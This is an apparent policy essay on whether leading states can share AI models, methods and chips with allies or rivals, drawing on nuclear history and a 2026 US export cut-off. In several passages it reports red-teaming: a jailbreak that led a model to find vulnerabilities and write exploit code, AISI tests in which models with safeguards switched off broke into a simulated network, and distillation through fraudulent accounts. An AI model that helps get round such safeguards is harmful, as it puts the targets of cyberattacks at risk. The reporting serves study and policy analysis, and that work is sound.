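These studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Civilian help probably makes weapons somewhat easier to build, but dependence on the supplier gives a country more to lose by trying. Enrichment and reprocessing plants add far more to a country's ability to build weapons and make it less dependent on the supplier. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow's *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014) supports this by linking proliferation to IAEA technical help with the fuel cycle, the processes that make and recycle reactor fuel. That result is a problem for plans to have an international body share AI, because running a payment through such a body does not make it safe.

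The treaty may also offset some of the harm done by the nuclear assistance that persuades states to join it. Stafford and Trager note that Fuhrmann found that members were less likely to start a weapons programme. But a government with no interest in the bomb has little reason not to sign, so this result also has a selection problem.

### India's test in 1974

In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the deal predated the IAEA's inspection system and included no effective way to check this. India separated plutonium from the reactor's used fuel in its own plant, and in May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device. It called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion and so denied breaking its promise.

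Canada cut off nuclear cooperation, but India kept the reactor, the plutonium and the engineers who had learned from them. The suppliers could only tighten the terms for other countries. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to set common export rules. In 1978 the United States began to require importing countries to accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities, including those they had built themselves, and the group followed in 1992. The United States also pressed other suppliers over proposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. According to Miller, it at least partly succeeded in stopping the sales or strengthening their safeguards in all five cases.

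Nuclear suppliers still have no reliable way to take back technology they have supplied. Ford notes in the *Fletcher Forum* that governments have made various proposals for dealing with states that leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that the only result is a non-binding Security Council resolution from 2009. The resolution encourages suppliers to arrange for the return of what they provided. An AI agreement that relied on departing members to return their chips would have the same weakness.

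### What inspectors can count

The agreements after 1974 rely on the fact that nobody can build a nuclear weapon without fissile material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly enough for a first bomb. This material can be in only one place at a time, and inspectors can weigh what enters a plant, what leaves and what remains, then ask about any difference.

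Model weights have none of these properties. Anyone with access can copy them without reducing the original, so an inspector who finds the authorised copy in place learns nothing about other copies. Know-how is no easier to audit. Chips are the closest equivalent to fissile material because they are physical, scarce and made by a few firms. But nobody keeps records of them comparable to the IAEA's, as the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records shows. Even a perfect record of where the chips were would not show what they were running.

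Nuclear suppliers can also draw a fairly clear technical line between civilian and military use. Fuel for most power reactors is about 3% to 5% uranium-235, and a bomb needs far more, so a country that wants to use the fuel for weapons must first build or hide an enrichment plant. AI has no equally clear line. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software can also find them in an enemy's, and the user may need to change only the request.

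The nuclear comparison holds better for dependence on a supplier. A laggard that needs regular chip deliveries, or daily access to a model in another country, is in much the same position as a state that imports reactor fuel. In both cases, the supplier can see some of what its customer is doing.

Sharing an AI model can be less dangerous in the long run than sharing nuclear technology, because AI models become outdated faster. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, and a simple bomb from the 1950s would still frighten a neighbour today. A two-year-old AI model is well behind the frontier, so if a leading state shares the wrong model, the damage may fade as long as that state keeps its lead. The exception is a model that has already crossed a dangerous threshold, such as being able to help an amateur make a biological weapon, because it remains just as useful for that purpose when newer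 models appear.

### Sharing weapons technology with allies

The United States has also shared nuclear capability for explicitly military purposes, and it treated Britain, the rest of NATO and France differently from one another. British scientists had worked on the wartime bomb under a partnership agreed in 1943, which Baylis, in *The UK and the Origins of Non-Proliferation Treaty*, describes as close. Congress ended the partnership with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which barred the transfer of nuclear weapons information to other countries. This made the British programme slower and more expensive, but Britain decided within months to build its own bomb, tested one in 1952 and tested a hydrogen bomb in 1957.

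In 1958 Congress allowed fuller exchanges with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on nuclear weapons, which only Britain had done. The two countries signed an agreement that summer. Britain went on to build warheads based on American designs and, from the 1960s, bought American missiles for its submarines. It gained a better arsenal for less money but became much more dependent on Washington. The United States lost little by sharing with an ally that could do most of the work alone. But the 1958 rule also gave other allies a reason to build a bomb, since they would get help afterward, whereas a side payment should give a weaker state a reason not to build its own.

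Other NATO members hosted nuclear weapons that they could not use alone. In the early 1960s Britain also had 60 American Thor missiles under a two-key system, in which a British officer controlled the launch and an American officer armed the warhead. Elsewhere in Europe, American custody was sometimes weak. When members of Congress toured NATO bases in 1960, they found allied aircraft standing ready with American bombs, and in one case the only American control was a sentry with a rifle. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered electronic locks for nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without an American code.

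This arrangement gave allies protection and some influence over planning, but no independent arsenal. It also alarmed Moscow, which feared that joint control would eventually give West Germany the ability to use nuclear weapons. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) describes the settlement of this dispute as a successful case of superpower cooperation that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The treaty forbids transferring nuclear weapons or control over them, which NATO governments interpreted as allowing American weapons on allied soil under American custody. A leader that shares military AI with its allies may similarly have to reassure a rival about who can order its use.

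West Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands all hosted American nuclear weapons, and none pursued its own. The locks and keys on those weapons probably mattered less to them than their alliance with the United States. In Kroenig's main model, a defence pact with a nuclear power reduced the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by about 83%, though this result only just passes a lenient test of statistical significance. Security guarantees may therefore explain some of the restraint that histories of the treaty attribute to civilian technology. In 2017 the Carnegie Endowment published a proposal to use these guarantees more deliberately, by "buying out" allies' sensitive nuclear programmes with political, economic and military assistance.

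France tested its first bomb in 1960 without American help and left NATO's military command in 1966. In the 1970s the Nixon administration secretly began to help France. Richard Ullman's *The Covert French Connection* (1989) revealed how the help worked. American law prevented officials from handing over weapons designs, so French scientists described what they planned to do and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track, a practice known as "negative guidance".

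Such hints save an ally months of work on a bad idea, and the leader can stop giving them at any time. The ally must also reveal its plans first, so the leader learns a good deal about the programme it is helping. An AI developer could do the same by telling an ally's laboratory which of its planned training methods will fail. But hints help only a country that already has a serious programme, and France, like Britain, got help after it had built the bomb.

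### Reagan's offer at Reykjavik

At Reykjavik in October 1986, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came close to agreeing to eliminate all ballistic missiles, and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. The obstacle was the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's programme to develop missile defences, which Gorbachev wanted to confine to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused, but offered to share the finished system with the Soviet Union so that neither side would need to fear the other.

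Gorbachev answered that he could not take the offer seriously, because the United States would not even share oil-drilling equipment, machine tools or dairy machinery. The complaint was fair, since the United States and its allies had spent decades restricting exports of much less sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. Reagan may well have meant what he said, but he would leave office in little more than two years, long before the system could work. By the time it was ready, the Soviet Union would have given up its missiles, and a later president would have had little reason to keep Reagan's promise.

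This is an almost pure example of Fearon's commitment problem, and an offer to share advanced AI once the leader has built it would have the same weakness. Reagan could have made his promise more believable by first allowing the sale of some of the things on Gorbachev's list. Similarly, if the United States offered to share a future AI system, Chinese officials would probably first ask which chips they could buy now.

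## How does shared AI know-how become military power?

Nuclear assistance did most to spread the bomb when it taught a country to make its own fissile material. AI know-how could have a similar effect by teaching a laggard to build systems the leader never gave it. But a country that learns to train models won't immediately have a better army, and the leader needs a rough estimate of the delay. The leader has time to stay ahead or stop teaching if an ally's armed forces will take fifteen years to use what they learn, but probably not if they will take one year.

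### From a lesson to a weapon

Suppose American researchers teach an ally's laboratory to train models that recognise faint patterns in noisy recordings, and the ally's navy wants to use the method to find submarines. Five things have to happen first:

1. **Acquisition.** The laboratory gets the method working on its own computers, which usually takes more than reading a description.
2. **Adaptation.** Engineers retrain the model on the navy's sonar recordings, which are secret, incomplete and full of fishing boats.
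3. **Training.** Sonar operators learn when to trust the model and when to ignore it.
4. **Organisation.** The navy decides who may act on a detection, which patrols to change and whose budget pays.
5. **Fielding.** The navy fits the system to enough ships and aircraft, and makes it work against an enemy that is trying to fool it.

The advantage then lasts until the other side builds quieter submarines or a similar system of its own. A delay at any step delays the whole result, so the same lesson can help one recipient much more than another. If a country has an excellent navy but weak AI laboratories, acquisition is the step holding it back, and the lesson removes that obstacle. A country with good laboratories but a disorganised navy would gain little.

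### The case for a long delay

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz explained the spread of military innovations by how much money and organisational change they require. Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but require fairly little change to an army's existing routines. Suicide bombing is cheap, but older militant groups with settled habits, such as ETA and the Provisional IRA, did not adopt it. Aircraft carriers require both money and reorganisation. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, then fell behind Japan and the United States while its air force controlled the navy's aircraft.

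Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that imitation has become harder as weapons have become more complex. Germany had a battleship to rival the British *Dreadnought* in service within about three years. Despite extensive espionage, China put its J-20 stealth fighter into service in 2017, about twelve years after the American F-22, and at first with Russian engines. A modern aircraft has so many interacting parts that designing one takes experience that stolen blueprints don't contain.

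Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe similarly argued in *Engines of Power* (2023), drawing on the history of electricity, that a general-purpose technology changes warfare through many separate applications, which take decades to develop and depend on a strong civilian industry. Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) adds that countries gain most from such a technology by spreading it through the whole economy, which requires many competent engineers as well as a few brilliant inventors.

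These theories are more reassuring about weak recipients than strong ones. South Korea and Israel have capable armed forces, advanced industries and many engineers, so they could probably absorb AI much faster than the average state. Ding's argument also suggests that ordinary training programmes deserve more weight than they usually get in plans for sharing AI. Ten thousand well-trained engineers may add more to a country's power over twenty years than one secret method, which will be out of date long before then.

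### What general models change

The case for expecting a delay is weaker for a general AI model than for a stealth fighter, because a state can copy the model quickly and exactly. The model can also do many kinds of work from instructions in ordinary language, so a defence ministry doesn't need a separate research project for each use. Horowitz argued in a 2018 article that military AI would spread quickly if it stayed close to civilian AI and more slowly if armed forces needed specialised systems.

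Cyber operations provide the clearest evidence so far. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. In earlier tests, AISI's designers had planted a weak route for models to find, but they planted none in this one. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports the results for three OpenAI models working without human help. The times and costs come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

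| Model | Runs in which it broke in | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Besides applying known techniques, the two Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this in its earlier tests. The first model to complete AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network did so only in April. The results also support OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models its highest cyber rating, "Critical". OpenAI applies that rating to a model that can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

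Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes several conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automatic defences but no security team watching it. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they still had no passwords. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which left less to search but also fewer ways in. However, the models had no internet access, and AISI regards the result as a minimum for what they can do.

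The setup error is perhaps the less serious limitation, because real attackers often get a similar foothold by tricking an employee. The lack of a security team matters more for military use, because an armed force may want to stay hidden inside an enemy's network for months and disable it on a chosen day, which this test did not attempt. Even so, a cyber unit normally spends years training people for this work, and it could now buy much of their skill for a few hundred dollars a target.

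Without safeguards, such a model therefore shortens acquisition, adaptation and training all at once. The effect on the later steps is smaller:

| Step | Usual cause of delay | What a general model changes |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | Researchers have to reproduce the method | The model can write and correct much of the code |
| Adaptation | Each use needs its own system | One model serves many uses, but still needs the recipient's secret data |
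| Training | Specialists take years to train | A force needs fewer specialists, but its officers must still judge the model's work |
| Organisation | Services compete, and rules and habits change slowly | Little |
| Fielding | Factories, secure networks and realistic tests take time | A lot for software, little for ships and missiles |

### What armed forces have done with commercial models

Several armed forces have quickly adopted general-purpose AI models. By July 2025 the US Defense Department had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. That December it gave about three million military and civilian staff access to GenAI.mil, a website that first offered Google's Gemini models. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that by March 2024 the Israeli military was using Microsoft and OpenAI systems nearly 200 times as much as before the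 Hamas attack of October 2023.

Chinese suppliers have used models that anyone can download. Reuters reported in October 2025, based on procurement notices, patents and research papers, that several were building on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In February 2025, the state-owned arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle running on DeepSeek's technology, weeks after DeepSeek released its best-known model.

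This evidence is good on the early steps but poor on the later ones. A company can put a new model into a demonstration vehicle within weeks, but that is not the same as fielding a weapon. An assistant for three million staff may save hours of paperwork without changing how an army fights. The Israeli figures are harder to dismiss because they come from a war, but they measure use rather than what the army gained from it.

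Whether a payment in AI know-how is dangerous can depend on how long the rival takes to turn it into military power. Suppose that what a leader teaches a rival will eventually raise the rival's chance of winning a war by 15 percentage points, and that the war would destroy 10% of what the two sides are dividing. Spread over ten years, the gain is 1.5 points a year, far below Powell's threshold for war of about 11 points in one period. If AI shortened the process to a single year, the full 15-point gain would exceed that threshold.

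### Why know-how is hard to limit

How much a recipient learns depends heavily on how the leader teaches it. In 1976 a US Defense Department task force examined this question for American exports, mainly with the Soviet bloc in mind. Its chairman was J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip-maker Texas Instruments. The Bucy report, *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology*, ranked ways of transferring technology by how well they convey the ability to design and make things:

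| Effectiveness | Ways of transferring technology, from most to least effective |
|---|---|
| High | Turnkey factories (complete plants that the supplier builds and starts up); licences with extensive teaching; joint ventures; technical exchanges with continuing contact; training in advanced fields; production equipment with know-how |
| Medium | Engineering documents and technical data; consulting; licences with know-how |
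| Low | Documented proposals; production equipment without know-how; commercial visits; licences without know-how; products without maintenance and operating data; undocumented proposals; commercial literature; trade exhibitions |

Active, continuing contact transfers the most know-how because the supplier's engineers can correct the recipient's mistakes. A finished product transfers much less, since taking it apart seldom shows how it was made. The task force therefore wanted the government to focus its controls on design and manufacturing know-how and worry less about most finished goods. It based this ranking on the judgement of people from industry and government, not on measurements, but the ranking fits well with Gilli and Gilli's later argument about experience.

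In AI, the nearest equivalent of a turnkey factory would be a data centre where the leader's and the ally's engineers train a frontier model together. Some versions of a joint project would amount to this. Belfield's partnership could limit the transfer of know-how by giving most partners the finished model and only a few of their engineers a place in the training team. Giving an ally access to a model resembles selling it a product such as a lathe, but a model that is good at AI research can also help its user build another model. The gap between selling products and teaching skills is therefore narrower in AI than it was in Bucy's time.

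The leader also can't take back know-how once it has taught it, as Canada found with India's nuclear engineers. For the same reason, the Bucy task force put little faith in recipients' promises not to use know-how for military purposes. Inspectors can look for a missing machine, but skills are harder to track because an engineer can use them in a civilian laboratory one year and a military one the next.

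Engineers also take their skills to new employers. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of Microsoft Research Asia, the laboratory that Bill Gates set up in China in 1998. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Other countries also benefited from the laboratory. In 2015 a team there introduced residual networks, a design that greatly advanced deep learning around the world. A leading state that bans all contact would lose discoveries like this one.

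Know-how is especially hard to limit because the recipient can use it to build what the leader chose not to give. The leader can share a model with safeguards that make it refuse to plan cyberattacks, but a laggard that has learned to train such a model can leave the safeguards out. It would then have something like the systems AISI tested.

Much of the most valuable know-how belongs to companies, which guard it even from friendly outsiders. The independent evaluator METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Before METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A government that promised such methods to an ally would first have to obtain them from companies that consider even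 a description too revealing.

### Sharing methods or sharing chips

Export controls have concentrated on chips, but the recent growth in model capabilities has come mainly from *algorithmic progress*, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Algorithmic progress means improvements in methods that get more capability from the same amount of computing. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

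That is a large but no longer extraordinary amount of computing. At 40% of their peak speed, about 32,000 Nvidia H100 chips could do it in three months, roughly a seventh of the Oxford Martin memo's count for China. A developer also needs chips for the experiments that come before the final training run. Still, a mid-sized power with one large data centre may be closer to having the hardware for a frontier model than to having the know-how to train one.

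Some of the missing knowledge concerns reinforcement learning, the stage after a model has learned to predict text, when developers train it to solve problems by rewarding good results. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives figures from Kaplan's post for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. The models were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. A laggard that already has a decent model could therefore gain a lot from reinforcement-learning methods alone.

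A rough calculation shows how much methods might be worth in chips. Suppose the leader has 75 units of compute and the laggard 5, and the laggard's methods are a year behind. If the leader shares its current methods, the laggard's 5 units can do what a larger number could do before. How much larger depends on how fast methods improve:

| Yearly improvement in methods | What the laggard's 5 units are then worth | Extra chips that would have the same effect |
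|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15 units | 10 units |
| 6 times | 30 units | 25 units |
| 16 times | 80 units | 75 units |
| 60 times | 300 units | 295 units |

The lowest rate comes from a study of training between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a rate of about six. The two highest rates are the ends of the range in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which estimates how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability fell between 2023 and 2025. This is close to what a laggard is trying to do. But laggards can already learn from published research and the leader's products, so some of the improvement would reach them without any payment.

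Even at a rate of six, a year's worth of methods would be worth five times the laggard's entire stock of chips. A leader that rationed chips but shared its best training methods would control only the smaller part of the payment. However, this calculation covers only training. An army would still need chips to run thousands of copies of a model at once.

The table may also overstate what a laggard with few chips would gain. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that many past improvements, including the transformer design behind current language models, helped more when developers used more compute. A method that saves the leader a lot of money might therefore do little for a laggard with one small data centre until it also receives chips. Forethought treats this as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic progress won't work without limits on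 compute. A leader that makes side payments in both methods and chips may also give away more power than the separate estimates suggest.

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to find better methods. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the pace of progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. In this model, ten times the labour alone makes progress about 3.5 times as fast, ten times the compute alone makes it about 2.8 times as fast, and ten times both makes it ten times as fast.

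A laggard that received this year's methods but had few researchers and chips would catch up once and then fall behind again, while one that received continuing training and compute could keep up. Bucy's ranking reflects the same distinction, since in it a technical document conveys less than a long working relationship. If the leader wants its payment to lose value over time, it should hand over a finished method rather than set up a permanent joint laboratory, though the recipient will notice the difference.

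Better methods also make secret projects easier, which is a problem for agreements that rely on monitoring large data centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, raises this concern about Plan A, a proposed agreement that would make algorithmic progress public on the theory that only monitored data centres are large enough to exploit it. If frontier models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, unmonitored data centres could become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replies that the most dangerous capabilities may still need a lot of compute. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that recent methods would cut this to about 10²⁶, which is still hard to hide. They disagree about how long monitoring large data centres would be enough, but each method the leader shares shortens that time.

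### Safety research as shared know-how

Sharing safety research looks like an exception, since a leader benefits when other countries' AI systems are less likely to cause a disaster. In the early 1960s, the United States shared basic designs for the electronic locks on its nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union. Bucknall and colleagues think this was possible because both sides wanted to prevent an accidental war and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

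AI safety research is often harder to separate from the rest of the technology. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards the ones they prefer, makes models better behaved and also more useful. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish four risks in working on safety with a rival:

- The research may advance the most capable AI systems everywhere.
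- It may help the rival more than the state that shares it.
- It may reveal other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid or computer networks.
- It may give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

A leader worried about relative gains will care most about the rival catching up, but the other risks can also cost it power. Bucknall and colleagues assessed four areas of research and judged two of them less difficult than the others:

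| Area | Main concerns | Suitability for work with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Verification (ways to check claims about AI systems, chips or data centres) | Inspectors may learn about hardware or security; a rival may build in a way to cheat | Better |
| Protocols (shared safety procedures and standards) | States may shape the standards to suit themselves | Better |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and research software) | The same tools can serve other purposes, and a rival may tamper with them | Worse |
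| Evaluations (tests of what models can do) | Some test methods also improve models, and tests of weapons skills may reveal secrets | Worse |

Sharing evaluations can also spread AI capability, though less obviously than sharing computers. To find out whether a model is dangerous, testers have to get it to perform at its best, and the techniques they use may be useful in themselves. For example, asking a model to think step by step began as a simple way to get better answers, and developers later built the idea into some of their products. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives a state that wants the skill a target to work toward.

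There are exceptions within each area. General software for running tests, such as the British government's Inspect, probably reveals little. A jointly owned research cluster could serve military purposes, but the partners might notice. Verification work can become risky if it requires detailed knowledge of the other side's chips. Bucknall and colleagues do not rule out cooperation on infrastructure or evaluations. They base their judgements on reasoning about each area and on historical examples, so these judgements indicate where problems are likely but do not measure how much capability a transfer would convey.

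Their paper also leaves the benefits of each area for later research, but those benefits matter a great deal for side payments. Protocols are fairly safe to share largely because they contain what both sides already know. That also makes them poor side payments, since no government will close a national AI programme in return for a safety manual it could have written itself. Verification research offers more, because a method for checking data centres may allow an agreement that both sides want but neither would otherwise trust. But the leader gains as much from that agreement as the laggard, so the laggard may reasonably refuse to count the research as compensation.

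Sharing knowledge of how to protect model weights can benefit both the leader and the state it helps. An ally with better security is less likely to lose the leader's technology to thieves, so the leader has a selfish reason to help. Bucknall and colleagues suggest sharing security standards and high-level methods while each country keeps its own arrangements secret. Giving a rival the same help has a drawback, because better security also makes the rival's laboratories harder to spy on, and the leader may be relying on its spies to learn how far behind the rival is.

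## Can a state share the use of a model without handing over the model?

A leader can let a laggard use a model without teaching the laggard's engineers how to build one, knowledge the leader couldn't take back. How much control the leader keeps depends on where the model runs, who operates the machines and whether anyone else holds a copy of the weights.

### From supervised use to released weights

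Suppose the United States promises an ally's ministries the use of an American frontier model. In the most cautious arrangement, the model runs in an American data centre and the ministries send it requests through an API. They can use it to write software, analyse documents or look for flaws in government networks, but they can't examine the weights or remove the safeguards. The company that owns the model can read requests, refuse them and close the account within minutes.

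An owner can vary this kind of access by user and by request. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and is for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer, and at first only a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defending important software, could use it. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request to Fable 5. If a request looks like an attempt to get help with a cyberattack, they stop Fable 5 from answering and pass the request to a weaker model. A leading state could therefore give an ally's companies the restricted version and its cyber-defence agency the fuller one, without training two models.

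Such filters can separate civilian from military use only roughly. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many harmless requests in order to stop more harmful ones, and this annoys legitimate users. It also suspects that no company can yet make a model fully resistant to *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse.

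That precaution is awkward for a foreign government. If a defence ministry uses the model to find weaknesses in its own network, an American company keeps a list of those weaknesses for a month. The ministry may ask the company to keep no records, but that would make it harder for the company to notice somebody using the account to plan attacks.

The owner could instead run a copy of the model in the ally's country. The ally's data would stay in the country, and the service could keep running if an undersea cable were cut. The owner could encrypt the weights, employ the operators and require the machines to have a digital key renewed every few days, so that it could stop the service by refusing to renew the key. But the ally's government could seize the building, and anyone with physical access to the machines has a better chance of copying the weights. Chips with built-in locks might reduce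 that risk, or might guarantee the ally's access by leaving the owner no way to end it.

Once the ally has its own usable copy of the weights, the owner loses most of its control over the model. A licence can still require monitoring, as in Belfield's plan, but a developer that publishes the weights can't monitor how they are used. A foreign army can run the model on a closed network, retrain it on secret data and remove the safeguards.

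| Form of access | What the recipient can do | What the owner can see | Whether the owner can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised use on the owner's servers | Send requests, within the safeguards | Requests, answers and volume | At once |
| Use on the owner's servers without stored records | The same | Who uses the model, and how much | At once |
| Copy that the owner runs in the recipient's country | The same, with its data kept at home | Whatever the contract allows | Yes, unless the host government seizes the machines |
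| Weights licensed to the recipient | Run, retrain and alter the model | What inspectors find or the recipient reports | Only by withholding newer versions |
| Openly released weights | The same, and pass copies to anyone | Nothing | Only by not releasing the next model |

Even when its use is supervised, a recipient can copy some of the model's capability by training another model on its answers. For example, Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

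### The cut-off of June 2026

In June 2026 the US government withdrew two frontier models from foreign users within hours. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On 12 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, whether they lived abroad or worked in the United States. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government was recalling a product deployed to hundreds of millions of people over a narrow jailbreak.

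Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which drew on a copy of the letter. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) reports a more defensive reason from an official, who said the models should stay locked until the government had strengthened its own systems. The same official said Anthropic had ignored a request to delay the release, but a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved it.

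Anthropic later tested how much the jailbreak had added. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could also reproduce the single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Commerce Department researchers agreed that Fable 5's safeguards, both old and new, were extraordinarily strong. The order may therefore have done little to keep dangerous skills from China.

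The order's legal basis was also uncertain. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls two of its features novel. The department treated a model itself as a controlled item, whereas an earlier rule had covered only weights, and it treated remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to grant the power Lutnick had just used. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the order.

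The procedure offered foreign governments little reassurance, because one department could cut off an ally without first consulting the diplomats who manage the alliance. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to.

The government eased the controls in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). The institutions' foreign employees could use it too. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 returned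 worldwide on 1 July, after 19 days. Mythos 5 returned only to the approved American organisations, while Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about its foreign partners. Anthropic also promised designated US agencies expanded early access to future models that could affect national security.

### How allies responded

The European Commission objected more to the unequal treatment than to restricting a dangerous model. *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (Bertuzzi, 2026) quotes its spokesman Thomas Regnier, who accepted that the new models raised serious security concerns but said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, called Europe an economic opportunity, not a security risk. The Commission then negotiated with the White House, since Anthropic could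 not restore access by itself.

Some politicians in the member states went further. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, proposed that the EU consider hosting Anthropic within its borders, according to Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access*. In France, the presidential candidate Gabriel Attal compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz. Jordan Bardella in France and Geert Wilders in the Netherlands, who disagree with Attal on most other issues, also called for European AI.

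Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed overreliance on certain models and said it was never a good idea to have only one option. Britain asked for an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported a source's view that Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment and that the administration was more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, took the episode as evidence that the country needed its own AI capability.

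These governments did something milder. The EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals, in the same weeks that Washington was restricting their access to models. The EU launched its programme for technological sovereignty in early June, before the cut-off, so the cut-off cannot have caused it. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere said the prevailing attitude among governments was to work with the American system where possible and build around it otherwise. Cohere sells an alternative to American models, but the executive's description fits what the governments did.

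Access for foreign governments remained slow and uncertain after July. The EU waited three months for access to Anthropic's most powerful model, as Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported in September. According to sources cited in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, the White House was by then also approving the lists of organisations that received early access from Anthropic and OpenAI, although it called the scheme voluntary. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Allies therefore had no published rules for judging when they might lose access again.

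### The dispute over British testing

Britain's AISI helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the June release. In September, Anthropic gave its next model, Mythos 5.1, only to American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

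The reason, Politico reported on 24 September, was that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior American official explained that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw the models, and that the companies were American.

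The policy lasted only a few weeks in this form. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it and developers could again give Britain early access. The companies and the White House did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In December the institute tested OpenAI's Astra models with their safeguards switched off, which supports the report because the institute could hardly have done this without OpenAI's help.

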